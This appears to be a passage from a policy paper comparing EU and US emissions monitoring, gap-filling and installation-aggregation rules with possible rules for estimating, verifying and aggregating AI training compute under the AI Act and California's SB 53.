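The hardware-based estimate resembles stack measurement. It covers whatever the chips did, so a developer doesn't need a new formula for each training technique. The parameter-based count is more like a fuel calculation, since the developer has to know every phase of training and how many tokens each used. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based estimate for regulation partly for this reason, and partly because it reveals less about a model's design and training data.

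Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists two peak rates for 16-bit numbers, about 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion operations per second. The higher rate applies only when the chip can skip half of the parameters because they are zero, which is unusual in training. A developer that multiplied the higher rate by a utilisation calculated from the lower one would double its estimate of the compute used.

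### Llama 3.1 405B

Few developers have published enough to let an outsider use both methods. Meta did so in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B. Its technical paper and model card give 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens, 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and a utilisation of between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 41%, which Meta reported for its main configuration of 16,384 chips, the results are:

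| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-based | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41 | 4.50 × 10^25 |

The hardware-based estimate is 19% higher. Over Meta's full range of utilisation, the gap runs from 10% to 25%.

Part of the gap comes from operations that the simple formula leaves out. In a step called attention, language models compare each token with earlier ones in the same text, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes such operations. If Meta also included them in its utilisation figure, as developers usually do, they account for nearly two-fifths of the gap.

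Idle time may explain much of the rest. Meta said that effective training time was above 90%, so restarts and other interruptions took up to a tenth of the period. If the chip-hours include those interruptions but the utilisation figure doesn't, the estimate counts idle chips as working ones. Deducting a full 10% would lower the estimate to 4.05 × 10^25, which is almost exactly the same as the detailed count.

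This match may be a coincidence. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced Llama's utilisation by only about 1%, and Meta's chip-hours may cover work besides the main training run. An auditor could ask Meta what the hours include, but an outsider can't tell from the published figures.

### Operations that developers need not declare

Chips often perform more operations than a developer has to declare. When a model makes a prediction, each of its layers produces intermediate results called activations, which the software uses again when it adjusts the parameters. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard some and recalculate them later, which is called recomputation. If the software recalculates everything, it makes the prediction twice, and the total rises from about six operations per parameter and token to about eight.

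Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers need not count recomputation. This makes sense if training compute is meant to indicate a model's capabilities, since recalculating an activation adds nothing to them. However, it means that the compute a developer declares can be lower than the compute its chips perform. Suppose the developer of the invented run used full recomputation and left it out of its 40% utilisation figure. Its declared compute would still be 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP, but its chips would have performed 1.18 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The declaration would be correct under the guidelines, but an auditor reading counters on the chips could easily conclude that it was false.

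A dishonest developer could exploit the same rule. If its chips performed 1.18 × 10^25 operations that all counted, it could claim that a quarter were recomputation to bring its declared total below the threshold.

Emissions regulators face a similar problem with biomass. Under the EU ETS, CO2 from sustainable biomass counts as zero even though it leaves through the same stack as CO2 from coal. An operator that measures its emissions can tell the two apart by having a laboratory analyse the radioactive carbon in gas samples, because fossil carbon contains practically none. A chip's total operation count has no such marker, so to find out how much was recomputation, an auditor would have to inspect the training code and settings or rerun part of the training with the same settings.

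Erben and colleagues had advised against excluding particular techniques from the definition of training compute, because a hardware-based estimate cannot separate operations by technique. The Commission's list also leaves out compute for evaluating models and for failed experiments, among other things. A developer that did any of this work on its training chips would have to record that compute separately.

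### What matching figures prove

Comparing two estimates can reveal honest errors. If DeepSeek had used all of V3's parameters in the simple formula, its parameter-based figure would have been about eighteen times too high, and comparing it with a sound hardware-based estimate would have exposed the mistake. Smaller errors are harder to find. If a developer forgot a phase that used 10% of its compute, the resulting error would be far smaller than the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues treat as suspicious, and would even fall within the twofold difference they accept between honest estimates.

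They also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a type of average that lies closer to the lower one. Suppose a developer submits figures of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just above it. Near a threshold, using the harmonic mean would reward a developer for understating one figure. A regulator could require developers to use the higher estimate unless they can explain the gap.

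Agreement between the two figures does little to rule out deliberate fraud. Suppose the 20-day run in the earlier example, which the developer reports as 16 days, trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 9.22 trillion tokens. With the true inputs, both methods give 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also underreports the tokens as 7.37 trillion, both give 8.85 × 10^24, so falsifying two inputs is enough to keep the estimates in agreement. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not detect this kind of fraud.

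The estimates may even agree by construction. Developers commonly work out utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second, using the same formula as the parameter-based count:

$$U = \frac{6 \times P \times D / L}{N \times H}$$

When a developer puts this value of *U* into the hardware-based formula, the number of chips, their peak rate and the running time all cancel:

$$C = N \times H \times L \times \frac{6 \times P \times D / L}{N \times H} = 6 \times P \times D$$

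If the developer calculated utilisation from the parameter and token counts, the hardware-based estimate repeats the parameter-based one, and a false token count would affect both equally. A regulator that asks for two estimates should therefore ask how the developer obtained its utilisation figure. Counters on the chips, adjusted for recomputation, would provide a more independent figure, although the developer usually controls those records too.

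Agreement between figures is much better evidence when they come from parties with opposing interests. The EU ETS rules for captured CO2 are an example. A plant that sends CO2 to an underground storage site can subtract it from its emissions, while the site's operator has to add it to its own account. The plant would therefore gain by overstating the quantity, and the operator by understating it. According to the European Commission, if both measure the transfer and get different results, they use the average unless the gap exceeds the uncertainty in the approved monitoring plan. In that case, they must report a cautiously adjusted figure, which the regulator has to approve.

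A bill from an independent cloud company could play a similar role for compute, because the customer wants to pay for fewer chip-hours and the cloud company wants to charge for more. Erben and colleagues also suggest checking electricity consumption, but this is less conclusive. Daily readings from the electricity supplier might show that the cluster was busy for 20 days instead of 16, but not whether the last four days were part of the same training run.

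*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to test what the chips were doing. A data centre keeps a register of all the work its chips perform, and a verifier reruns part of the declared work to check the register. The data centre then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a prohibited training run. In the false report above, the missing four days amount to 1.54 million chip-hours on 16,000 chips. The developer would have to leave them unexplained or invent other work to fill them, and the verifier could choose to rerun that invented work.

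Scher and Thiergart designed this for agreements between governments and consider it difficult, because the verifier needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets. They think many of their methods could also serve domestic regulation. A regulator checking a run close to a threshold might need to repeat only a small sample of the work, but it would still need a complete register, because repeating the declared 16 days perfectly would reveal nothing about the other four.

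## Missing data and default values

Meters fail, and an operator that has lost a week of readings still has to report a figure for that week. If it could report zero, a broken meter would save it money. Emissions regulators therefore prescribe how to fill the gap, usually with a figure high enough that the operator would be better off with a working meter. A regulator of training compute could do the same by counting chip time without logs at the chips' peak rate. Under that rule, losing two days of logs would push the invented run over the EU threshold.

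### Standard factors, substitute values and imposed estimates

Figures other than the operator's own measurements enter an emissions account in three ways:

- An operator that could measure something uses a **standard factor** because it is cheaper. The 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule in the earlier calculation for natural gas is one.
- An operator whose instrument has failed enters a **substitute value** for the missing period.
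- A regulator that has received no acceptable report **imposes an estimate** of its own.

A standard factor should be about right on average, but if operators can choose whether to use it, those who do will tend to be the ones whose emissions it understates. An operator whose gas releases 58 tonnes per terajoule understates its emissions by about 3% if it uses the standard factor, while one whose gas releases 54 has a reason to pay for laboratory analysis. The EU limits this problem by requiring large emitters to use higher tiers. A standard utilisation for AI training would have the same weakness. If developers could enter 40% without measuring, a developer that achieved 46% on the invented run would choose to do so, and its reported compute would stay below the threshold.

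Regulators can avoid this by setting the default deliberately high. The EU's second trading system covers fuel suppliers, mainly for road transport and buildings. Under Article 75l of the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024), a supplier that cannot establish at reasonable cost where its customers burn a fuel may assume that all of it goes to the covered sectors. The EU also sets default values for some imports. In China, a high default for coal gave power companies a motive to falsify their fuel tests.

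### How the EU fills gaps

Article 66 of the regulation requires an operator with missing data to enter a "conservative" substitute. If the monitoring plan has no written procedure for the gap, the operator must write one and send it to the regulator for approval. The regulation defines conservative assumptions as those that ensure annual emissions are not underestimated. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) accepts a figure that equals or exceeds the true one 95% of the time, although the definition, read literally, could require the highest figure imaginable. The Commission wrote this non-binding guidance for an earlier version of the regulation, but the definition has hardly changed.

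The size of the addition depends on which records survive. If the operator has a less accurate backup meter, it increases the backup reading by the difference in uncertainty:

$$Q = S \times (1 + u_S - u_T)$$

Here *S* is the backup reading, *u_S* is the backup meter's uncertainty, and *u_T* is the approved tier's uncertainty limit. If a gas meter that must meet tier 4 (±1.5%) fails for a month, and a backup meter with an uncertainty of 4% shows 20 million cubic metres, the operator enters 20.5 million.

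If only past readings are available, the guidance recommends using their average plus two standard deviations. Article 45 prescribes the same formula for missing concentrations in the stack. At a plant where CO2 averages 12% of the gas with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, each missing hour counts as 12.8%. If gas flow data are missing, the operator must instead calculate the flow from the materials or energy that went through the process.

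Article 70 obliges the regulator to make its own conservative estimate if the operator submits no verified report by the deadline, or if the report breaks the rules. The European Commission says that operators most often miss the deadline because they forgot to send the report or the verifier had not finished. If the monitoring data exist, the regulator can use them unchanged. If the data for one fuel are missing, it needs to estimate only that fuel.

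Much of the EU system relies on judgement. When nobody can quantify the uncertainty, the operator has to justify a safety margin, and the guidance suggests that the regulator and operator agree on the highest plausible value. US rules leave far less to negotiation.

### The US substitution procedure

Part 75, the US rules for stack measurement, prescribes a substitute value for every hour of missing data, and the plant's data system calculates it automatically. The value depends on the length of the outage and on the monitor's availability. *Percent monitor data availability in EPA CAMD's Power Sector Emissions Data* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2021) defines availability as the percentage of operating hours in which the monitor provided valid data. The calculation covers the previous 8,760 operating hours, equal to one year of continuous operation.

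The bands below apply to CO2 concentration and come from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, a continuously updated but unofficial online text of the rule. The last column is an invented example in which the monitor's readings averaged 11.6% CO2 in the hours just before and after the outage.

| Availability | Length of outage | Substitute for each missing hour | Example |
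|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 11.6% |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 12.2% |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after | 11.6% |
| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 12.5% |
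| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | 13.0% |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 14.0% |

The data system recalculates availability every operating hour, so a long outage gradually moves a plant down the table. A monitor with a perfect record falls below 95% availability after 438 hours of missing data, or about 18 days. Those hours then lower its availability for roughly another year of operation.

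The same bands apply to gas flow, but the operator uses up to 2,160 earlier hours when the plant was running at a similar load. Below 80% availability, the operator must enter the maximum potential flow, whatever the load. Operators therefore have more to lose from an unreliable flow monitor than from an unreliable concentration monitor. A plant running at half load could report about twice its true flow, whereas the highest concentration in the example is only 21% above the neighbouring readings.

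A new monitor has no past readings from which to fill gaps. J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures*, a commercial copy of the relevant rule, shows that an operator with no earlier valid CO2 readings must enter the maximum potential concentration from the first missing hour.

### How often US monitors fail

Operators in the US sulphur dioxide trading programme reported few gaps from early on. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) examined 5.32 million hourly records from the second quarter of 1996. Operators had substituted data less than 3% of the time, and average availability was 96%. *Substitute data in EPA CAMD's Power Sector Emissions Data* (EPA, 2021) put the share of substituted hours at 0.6% for 2015 to 2019. According to EPA, the median monitor had an availability of 99.7% for CO2 concentration and 99.9% for gas flow by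 the end of 2020.

EPA points out that operators have an incentive to avoid the higher substitute values. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), who all worked for the agency, include a complete data record and compliance incentives among the programme's fundamental elements in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*. In practice, about 42% of substituted hours used a method that EPA classified as highly likely to overestimate emissions.

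The incentive's contribution is harder to determine. Every plant in the programme faced the substitution rules, so there is no comparison group, and instruments may have improved over 25 years for other reasons. The availability figures are consistent with the rules having worked, but they would look much the same if some operators had hidden gaps by recording faulty readings as valid.

### When a high default makes honesty pay

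Suppose an operator can accept a default of *D* tonnes or pay *c* to establish its true emissions, *T*. At a price of *p* per tonne, the default costs *pD* and honest measurement costs *pT* + *c*. Measurement is cheaper when

$$c < p \times (D - T)$$

If a plant emits 500,000 tonnes a year and is assigned a default of 550,000 tonnes, it pays for an extra 50,000 tonnes. At €70 a tonne, this costs €3.5 million a year, which would be enough to buy a high-quality gas meter.

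The operator could also report *T* without measuring anything. If *q* is the probability that it gets caught and *F* is the total penalty, inventing the figure is cheaper than accepting the default when

$$q \times F < p \times (D - T)$$

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least €35 million to deter an operator that cared only about expected cost. With a 50% chance, €7 million would be enough. The operator would gain even more by inventing a figure below *T*.

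The default does not affect the operator's choice between measuring and inventing a figure. Measuring costs *pT* + *c* and inventing costs *pT* + *qF*, so the operator measures only if *c* is less than *qF*. A higher default discourages operators from using it, but does not make them choose honest measurement over fraud. For that, the regulator needs a good chance of catching fraud and a large enough penalty.

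Before an instrument fails, a high default gives the operator a reason to maintain the instrument and install a backup. After it fails, the operator may be unable to recover the missing readings. It can then only accept the default or invent data, and a higher default makes inventing data more tempting. Under Part 75, this temptation is greatest for the plants with the least reliable monitors.

### Counting unlogged chip time at the peak rate

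The invented run lasts 16 days on a cluster with a peak rate of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the developer loses the logs for two days, the other 14 days at 40% utilisation account for 7.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the two missing days at the full peak rate adds 2.76 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the calculated total to about 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, although the true total is 8.85 × 10^24. About 33 unlogged hours would be enough to bring the calculated total over the threshold.

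Developers pay no regulatory charge per operation, so a compute default gives them a reason to keep logs only if it would push the run over a threshold. For a run at 40% utilisation, counting everything at peak would multiply the total by 2.5, so a developer that used less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP could lose every log and remain below the EU threshold of 10^25. Meta's run was so far above that threshold that missing logs would not have changed which side it fell on. For the developer of the invented run, the default could determine whether it has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

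There is a reasonable case for the peak rate. The developer controls the logging software, knows the rule in advance and can keep a second copy of its logs for very little money, while the regulator may have no way to find out what happened in the missing hours. A cloud company might be responsible for the failure, but Article 65 of the EU's emissions regulation offers a precedent for holding the developer responsible anyway, since it requires an operator that outsources data collection to check the quality of the results.

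Still, the peak rate seems unfair after an honest failure. The two missing days would put the run over the threshold only if utilisation had been above about 82%, far outside the usual range. The default would therefore impose new duties on the developer for operations its chips almost certainly did not perform. Part 75's rules are less harsh on a first failure. A plant with a good record would enter something like the 90th percentile for a two-day gap in its CO2 readings.

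The peak rate would also give the developer a reason to copy the previous day's log into the gap. If it lost the logs by accident and the true total was below the threshold, its managers might even feel justified in copying the log. The regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the logging software to send a time-stamped copy of the log to an independent party every hour, so that nobody could fill a gap later without leaving a trace.

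Even then, the default can apply only to chip time the regulator knows about. A developer that trains for 20 days and declares 16 leaves no gap in its logs. But if the cloud company's bill shows 20 days, the regulator could treat the other four as unlogged training unless the developer showed that the chips had been doing something else. The run would then be over the threshold even if those four days counted at only 40%. The EU takes the same approach to fuel when a supplier cannot establish its final use.

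### A graduated rule for compute

A developer should first have to reconstruct the missing period from other records. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and usually record how many tokens it has processed. If the invented run trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters, and the checkpoints on either side of the gap were 0.92 trillion tokens apart, the parameter-based formula gives 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the two days. EU operators reconstruct a missing gas flow in a similar way. The developer could falsify the token counts as well, but a verifier could rerun a short stretch of training to test them.

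If reconstruction fails, the regulator could apply rising rates to successive portions of the missing time, much as income tax applies them to successive portions of income. The 5% and 20% limits below come from Part 75, and the example assumes that the highest utilisation in any logged hour was 45%.

| Portion of the run's chip time without logs | Utilisation to count | Hours in the invented run |
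|---|---|---|
| First 5% | Average of the logged hours (40%) | First 19 |
| From 5% to 20% | Highest logged hour (45%) | Next 58 |
| Beyond 20% | Full peak rate (100%) | The rest |

Two days of missing logs would bring the invented run to 8.93 × 10^24 FLOP, and four would bring it to 9.68 × 10^24. The run would cross the threshold after about 105 unlogged hours, more than a quarter of its length. Because the higher rates apply only to the additional hours, a developer with 21% of hours unlogged would gain little by forging a few hours of logs to get back under 20%.

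These limits are only illustrative. Under a milder rule, a developer could under-report its compute by switching off its logs whenever utilisation was unusually high. If it achieved 50% utilisation during a fifth of the invented run and counted that time at no more than 45%, it would hide at least 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2.5% of the total. If the regulator found that the developer had disabled logging deliberately, it could apply the full peak rate to the whole gap.

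Part 75 uses 720 hours of past readings, which is longer than the entire hypothetical run, so a developer might have to use data from earlier runs on the same cluster. The rule would also have to specify which peak rate applies. If it applied the H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, two unlogged days would bring the total to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the developer had trained only with 16-bit numbers.

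If a developer supplied no usable figure, the Commission could still act without a default value. Article 52 of the AI Act allows it to designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and Annex XIII lets it infer compute from estimates of training cost, training time or energy consumption. But this designation is optional, while Article 70 of the emissions regulation requires the regulator to make a conservative estimate.

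## What counts as one installation or one training run

A firm can stay below a legal threshold without falsifying any figure if the law lets it divide its activity into smaller pieces. The 20-day version of the invented run uses 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Its developer could stop after ten days, save the model and resume from the saved copy the next morning. If the law treated these as two runs, each would use about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer could report both as below the threshold.

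Operators are similarly tempted to stay outside the EU ETS, because a plant that enters needs allowances for all its emissions, not only those above some limit. A 20 MW boiler that burns natural gas at full load all year emits about 35,400 tonnes of CO2. At €70 per allowance, that costs €2.5 million before any free allowances, while a slightly smaller boiler outside the system needs none. The gap will narrow once the EU's second trading system starts to charge the suppliers of fuel to smaller factories.

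### How the EU adds up boilers

The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2024), the law behind the EU ETS, defines an installation, without reference to ownership, as a stationary technical unit where one or more listed activities take place, such as burning fuel or making cement. The installation also includes any directly associated activities that have a technical connection with the listed ones on that site and could affect emissions and pollution.

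For burning fuel, the threshold is a total rated thermal input of more than 20 MW. Rated thermal input is the rate at which a unit can take in energy from fuel. Annex I of the Directive sets out how to apply the threshold:

1. List all the fuel-burning units in the installation, including boilers, turbines, dryers, engines and flares.
2. Leave out units under 3 MW.
3. Add up the rest and compare the total with 20 MW.
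4. If the total is higher, put every fuel-burning unit in the permit, including the small ones. Only units that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste stay out.

Suppose a factory has boilers of 7, 6 and 5 MW and two heaters of 2.5 MW each. Together they add up to 23 MW, but only the boilers count, so the counted total is 18 MW and the factory stays outside the system. If the operator replaces the 5 MW boiler with an 8 MW one, the counted total rises to 21 MW, and the permit must then cover all 26 MW, including the heaters.

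A factory could also exploit the 3 MW exemption by installing many small boilers. Eight boilers of 2.9 MW could together burn fuel at a rate of 23.2 MW, but their total under the rule would be zero. The appeal is limited because eight small boilers usually cost more to buy and run than two large ones.

The threshold is based on how much fuel a plant could burn, so a boiler that runs for one week a year counts in full. A regulator can get the relevant figures from the equipment before the plant starts up, but no one can determine training compute from a cluster in the same way.

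### A coal yard and a dairy

The EU's Court of Justice explained what a technical connection means in *EPZ* (C-158/15, 2016). EPZ, a Dutch electricity company, stored coal in a yard across a public road from its power station and moved it by conveyor belt. The Court said that an associated activity must be indispensable to the listed activity and form part of its overall technical process. It held that the yard belonged to the installation because a coal-fired power station cannot run without coal.

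*Granarolo* (C-617/19) concerned a site split between two companies. The Italian dairy company Granarolo had a factory with a heating plant of more than 20 MW, which was in the EU ETS. In 2013 it built a second unit on the same site, of less than 20 MW, to produce heat and electricity. Four years later it sold this unit to the energy company E.ON and agreed to buy energy from it for 12 years. E.ON needed Granarolo's consent for work on the unit and had to compensate Granarolo if deliveries fell below a minimum. Granarolo had an option to buy the unit back.

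Granarolo then asked the Italian authorities to remove the unit's emissions from its permit. They refused, arguing that the factory and the unit were still one installation and that Granarolo still controlled both. They also argued that the aggregation rule exists to stop firms from dividing their emission sources until most small and medium-sized plants fall outside the system.

The Court ruled for Granarolo in 2021, subject to the Italian court's checks of the facts. The full judgment is in a Danish law report, MRF's *EU-Domstolens dom af 29. april 2021, 5. afd., sag C-617/19, Granarolo* (2021). Whether the two plants were one installation depended on physical facts rather than the contract. The heating plant could keep running if E.ON's unit broke down, and almost every factory has some energy supply, so supplying energy did not by itself make the two plants one installation. An installation's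 boundary can therefore run through a factory site, although in *EPZ* an installation extended across a public road.

The contract did matter in deciding who operated the unit, which was a separate question. E.ON owned the unit and could raise output to sell electricity to the public grid, or lower output and pay compensation. Granarolo's rights under the contract did not let it decide how much the unit emitted.

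The sale took the unit out of the EU ETS, although it stayed on the same site and could supply the same factory. The one safeguard the Court left regulators is EU law's ban on purely artificial arrangements that have no economic reality and serve only to gain an undue advantage. The judges saw no sign of such an arrangement here, because E.ON ran a genuine business of its own.

The aggregation rule in the original *Annex I* (2003) added up one operator's activities "in the same installation or on the same site", but the current version refers only to the same installation. An operator with two unconnected 15 MW boiler houses on one site would have exceeded the original threshold, but could now argue that they are separate installations, each below it.

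### Firms just below the limit

*Granarolo* is one case, so it cannot show how often firms split their plants. If many did, or if they chose smaller equipment to avoid the system, unusually many plants should be just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching and have found it among French firms just below 50 employees, the threshold for several labour rules.

The EU's registry is a poor source for finding bunching below 20 MW, because it lists only plants in the system. A researcher would need national records of smaller boilers, and would have to allow for manufacturers selling boilers in standard sizes. Bunching would be easier to see at 25,000 tonnes a year. Member states can exempt some plants below that level from trading but must still monitor their emissions. But a cluster of plants reporting 24,000 tonnes could mean that their operators had cut emissions or understated them.

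Some operators want to stay in the EU ETS because they receive free allowances. Since 2023, an operator whose plant drops to 20 MW or less because it changed its production process to reduce emissions can choose to remain in the system until the end of the current five-year period or the next one. Bunching of plants at or just below 20 MW would therefore understate the incentive to avoid a threshold that offers no such benefit, such as the one for training compute.

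### A counting rule for training compute

The AI Act and California's SB 53 would both combine the two ten-day runs of a developer who stops and restarts. The AI Act's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. Recital 111, which explains the threshold but is not binding by itself, mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer later does to the model counts as part of the same model. SB 53 adds the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer to that of the original run.

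Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that meet its wording but not its purpose. They also expect the idea of a single "training run" to become less clear as developers train in several stages or keep updating their models.

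A compute rule could replace the run with the released model as the thing to be measured, and borrow its other parts from the emissions rule:

| Question | EU ETS | Possible rule for compute |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | The installation | The released model |
| What is the total? | Rated thermal input of its fuel-burning units | Operations in every job that contributed to it |
| What can stay out? | Each unit under 3 MW, without an overall limit | Very small jobs, up to 1% of the threshold in total |
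| What connects two parts? | A role in the same technical process | Parameters, or training data made for the purpose |
| Does location matter? | Yes | No |
| Does ownership matter? | It helps decide who needs the permit | It helps decide who reports |

The 1% limit would prevent the compute version of the eight small boilers. In mathematical terms, the total for a model *M* is

$$C(M) = \sum_{j \in A(M)} c_j$$

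where *A*(*M*) is the set of jobs that contributed to the model and *c_j* is the number of operations in job *j*. Each job appears in the set only once, however many routes connect it to the model.

Compute can be counted twice when developers merge models, which means combining the parameters of several existing models, for example by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and merges them. The merged model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, because merging takes almost no compute. Adding the totals of the two versions would count the base model twice and give 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

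The rule has no time limit either. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and updates it every three months with another 3 × 10^23. The total would cross the threshold with the fourth update, although no single update would come close to it. A regulator might think it odd to impose new duties for such a small change, but restarting the count each year would let a developer spread a large run over several years.

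### One run on two clouds

If a developer trains one model on chips rented from two cloud companies, this is legally one training run, because both sets of chips work on the same parameters. It is hard to detect, though, because each company may see only a customer that used 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP and have no reason to suspect that another company supplied the other half.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list ways to enforce US export controls, including audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer. They classify these audits as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. If a developer split a training run between two cloud companies, an auditor would have to combine both companies' records to find it, and the developer might have rented the chips through two subsidiaries. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend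 stricter identity checks, including searches of corporate filings for hidden links between firms. SB 53 already counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, toward the threshold for a large developer. A compute rule could add up affiliates' training jobs in the same way.

### A base model from another firm

Many companies modify a model that someone else trained. As a rough criterion, the Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it does not.

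The criterion exempts companies that make small changes, but on its own it would miss some models that cross the threshold. If a company buys a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 30%, the total is 1.04 × 10^25. The buyer is below the one-third criterion, and the seller never reached the threshold. If a third company bought the result and added another 30%, the total would be 1.35 × 10^25, and still no company would have met the criterion. A modifier should therefore also have to notify the Commission when its work takes the total over the threshold.

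A company that builds on a model it bought would need the seller's figure for the compute used to train it. Annex XII of the AI Act lists what developers must tell companies that build on their models. The list includes the architecture and number of parameters, but not the training compute. The seller could pass on the figure with the model, much as a fuel supplier's invoice gives an operator a quantity it could not measure itself.

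### Synthetic data and distilled models

Suppose the developer of the invented run uses another model with 400 billion parameters to write 3 trillion of its training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total from 8.85 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. If the developer instead buys the same data from a supplier, its own chips perform none of those operations, and recital 111 does not address that case. This resembles *Granarolo*, where another company took over an activity that continued to serve the factory.

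The rule should count the compute used to make data to order, whoever makes it, including compute used for outputs that the buyer discards. Otherwise developers could report less compute by outsourcing the work. The rule should leave out data that was already public, because the developer usually cannot know how much compute went into it.

It is harder to decide whether to add the compute used to train the model that generated the data. The decision makes a large difference for DeepSeek's distilled models. In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its own reasoning model R1. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, generating the examples and training on them once would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Meta had trained Llama 3.3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter-based formula. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3,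 which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| What is counted | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's work on the distilled model | 2 × 10^21 |
| That work and Llama's training | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Those and V3's training | 9.6 × 10^24 |

The highest total is almost 5,000 times the lowest. It is only 4% below the EU threshold, without R1's own reinforcement learning.

None of these totals reliably indicates what the model can do. A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher but stronger than the compute spent on it directly would suggest. If the rule always added the teacher's compute, a small model that runs on a phone could exceed the threshold because its teacher was large. But if the teacher's compute were never added, a developer could train a teacher far above the threshold and release only the student.

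One compromise is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's when the same company or an affiliate trained both. The developer then has the figure, and could still argue that the student poses no systemic risk. For an outside teacher, the developer would count only the compute used to generate the data and would name the teacher in its documentation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not require adding the two models' compute together. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

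### Why pipes settle the question for boilers

An inspector can see which pipes and conveyor belts connect a factory's units. These connections stay in place while the plant runs, and cutting one may stop production, so the Court could ask whether Granarolo's heating plant would work without E.ON's unit. The same test fails for AI models. A later model gets much of its ability from an earlier one, but it no longer needs the earlier model once the developer has copied the parameters or collected the training data. The developer can then delete the earlier model.

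Each tonne of CO2 belongs to one installation, so a regulator can add up emissions across installations without double counting. A training job, however, can contribute to hundreds of models. Its operations may properly count toward each model's total, but adding those totals would greatly overstate the computation performed. This overlap doesn't matter for a threshold on each model, but under Christoph's tradable permits, someone would have to decide which developer pays for a shared base model.

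Aircraft are a better precedent than boilers. The European Union adds up flights by airline rather than by site, and exempts a commercial airline with fewer than 243 flights in each of three consecutive four-month periods or annual emissions below 10,000 tonnes. If nobody can identify who operated an aircraft, its owner counts as the operator. A compute regulator could similarly hold responsible the company that controls the training, or the owner of the chips if it cannot identify that company.

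It would also need a record of where each model came from. Developers could store a cryptographic hash of the parameters at the start and end of every job. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if the file does. If the hash from the end of one ten-day run matched the hash from the start of the other, that would connect the two runs, even if they took place on different continents.

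A developer could break the match by altering the parameters slightly and claiming that the second run had started from scratch. A verifier could probably detect this from the training log. A new language model with random parameters assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its initial error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is about ln(128,000), or 11.8, while a large trained model's is around 2. If the second run's log began near 2, the developer would have to explain what the model had already learned from. If the developer had falsified the log, a verifier could expose that by rerunning the first few steps. But checking the initial error would not reveal distillation, because a student model trained from random parameters also starts near 11.8.

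## What a verifier must establish and who may be one

A regulator may not have the staff to read training logs or rerun the first steps of a run. In the EU ETS, verifiers hired by operators do most of the equivalent work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067*, usually called the Accreditation and Verification Regulation, sets out what a verifier has to check and who can become one. The Commission amended it in 2020, 2024 and 2025.

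A verifier must reach reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that an emissions report contains no material misstatement. A misstatement is an error, omission or misrepresentation in the reported data. It is material if it is large or serious enough to change how someone should treat the report.

### One verification from contract to opinion

Suppose the operator of the power station that emits 500,000 tonnes a year reports only 480,000, because it lost about two weeks of gas readings when it replaced a meter in November and nobody noticed the gap.

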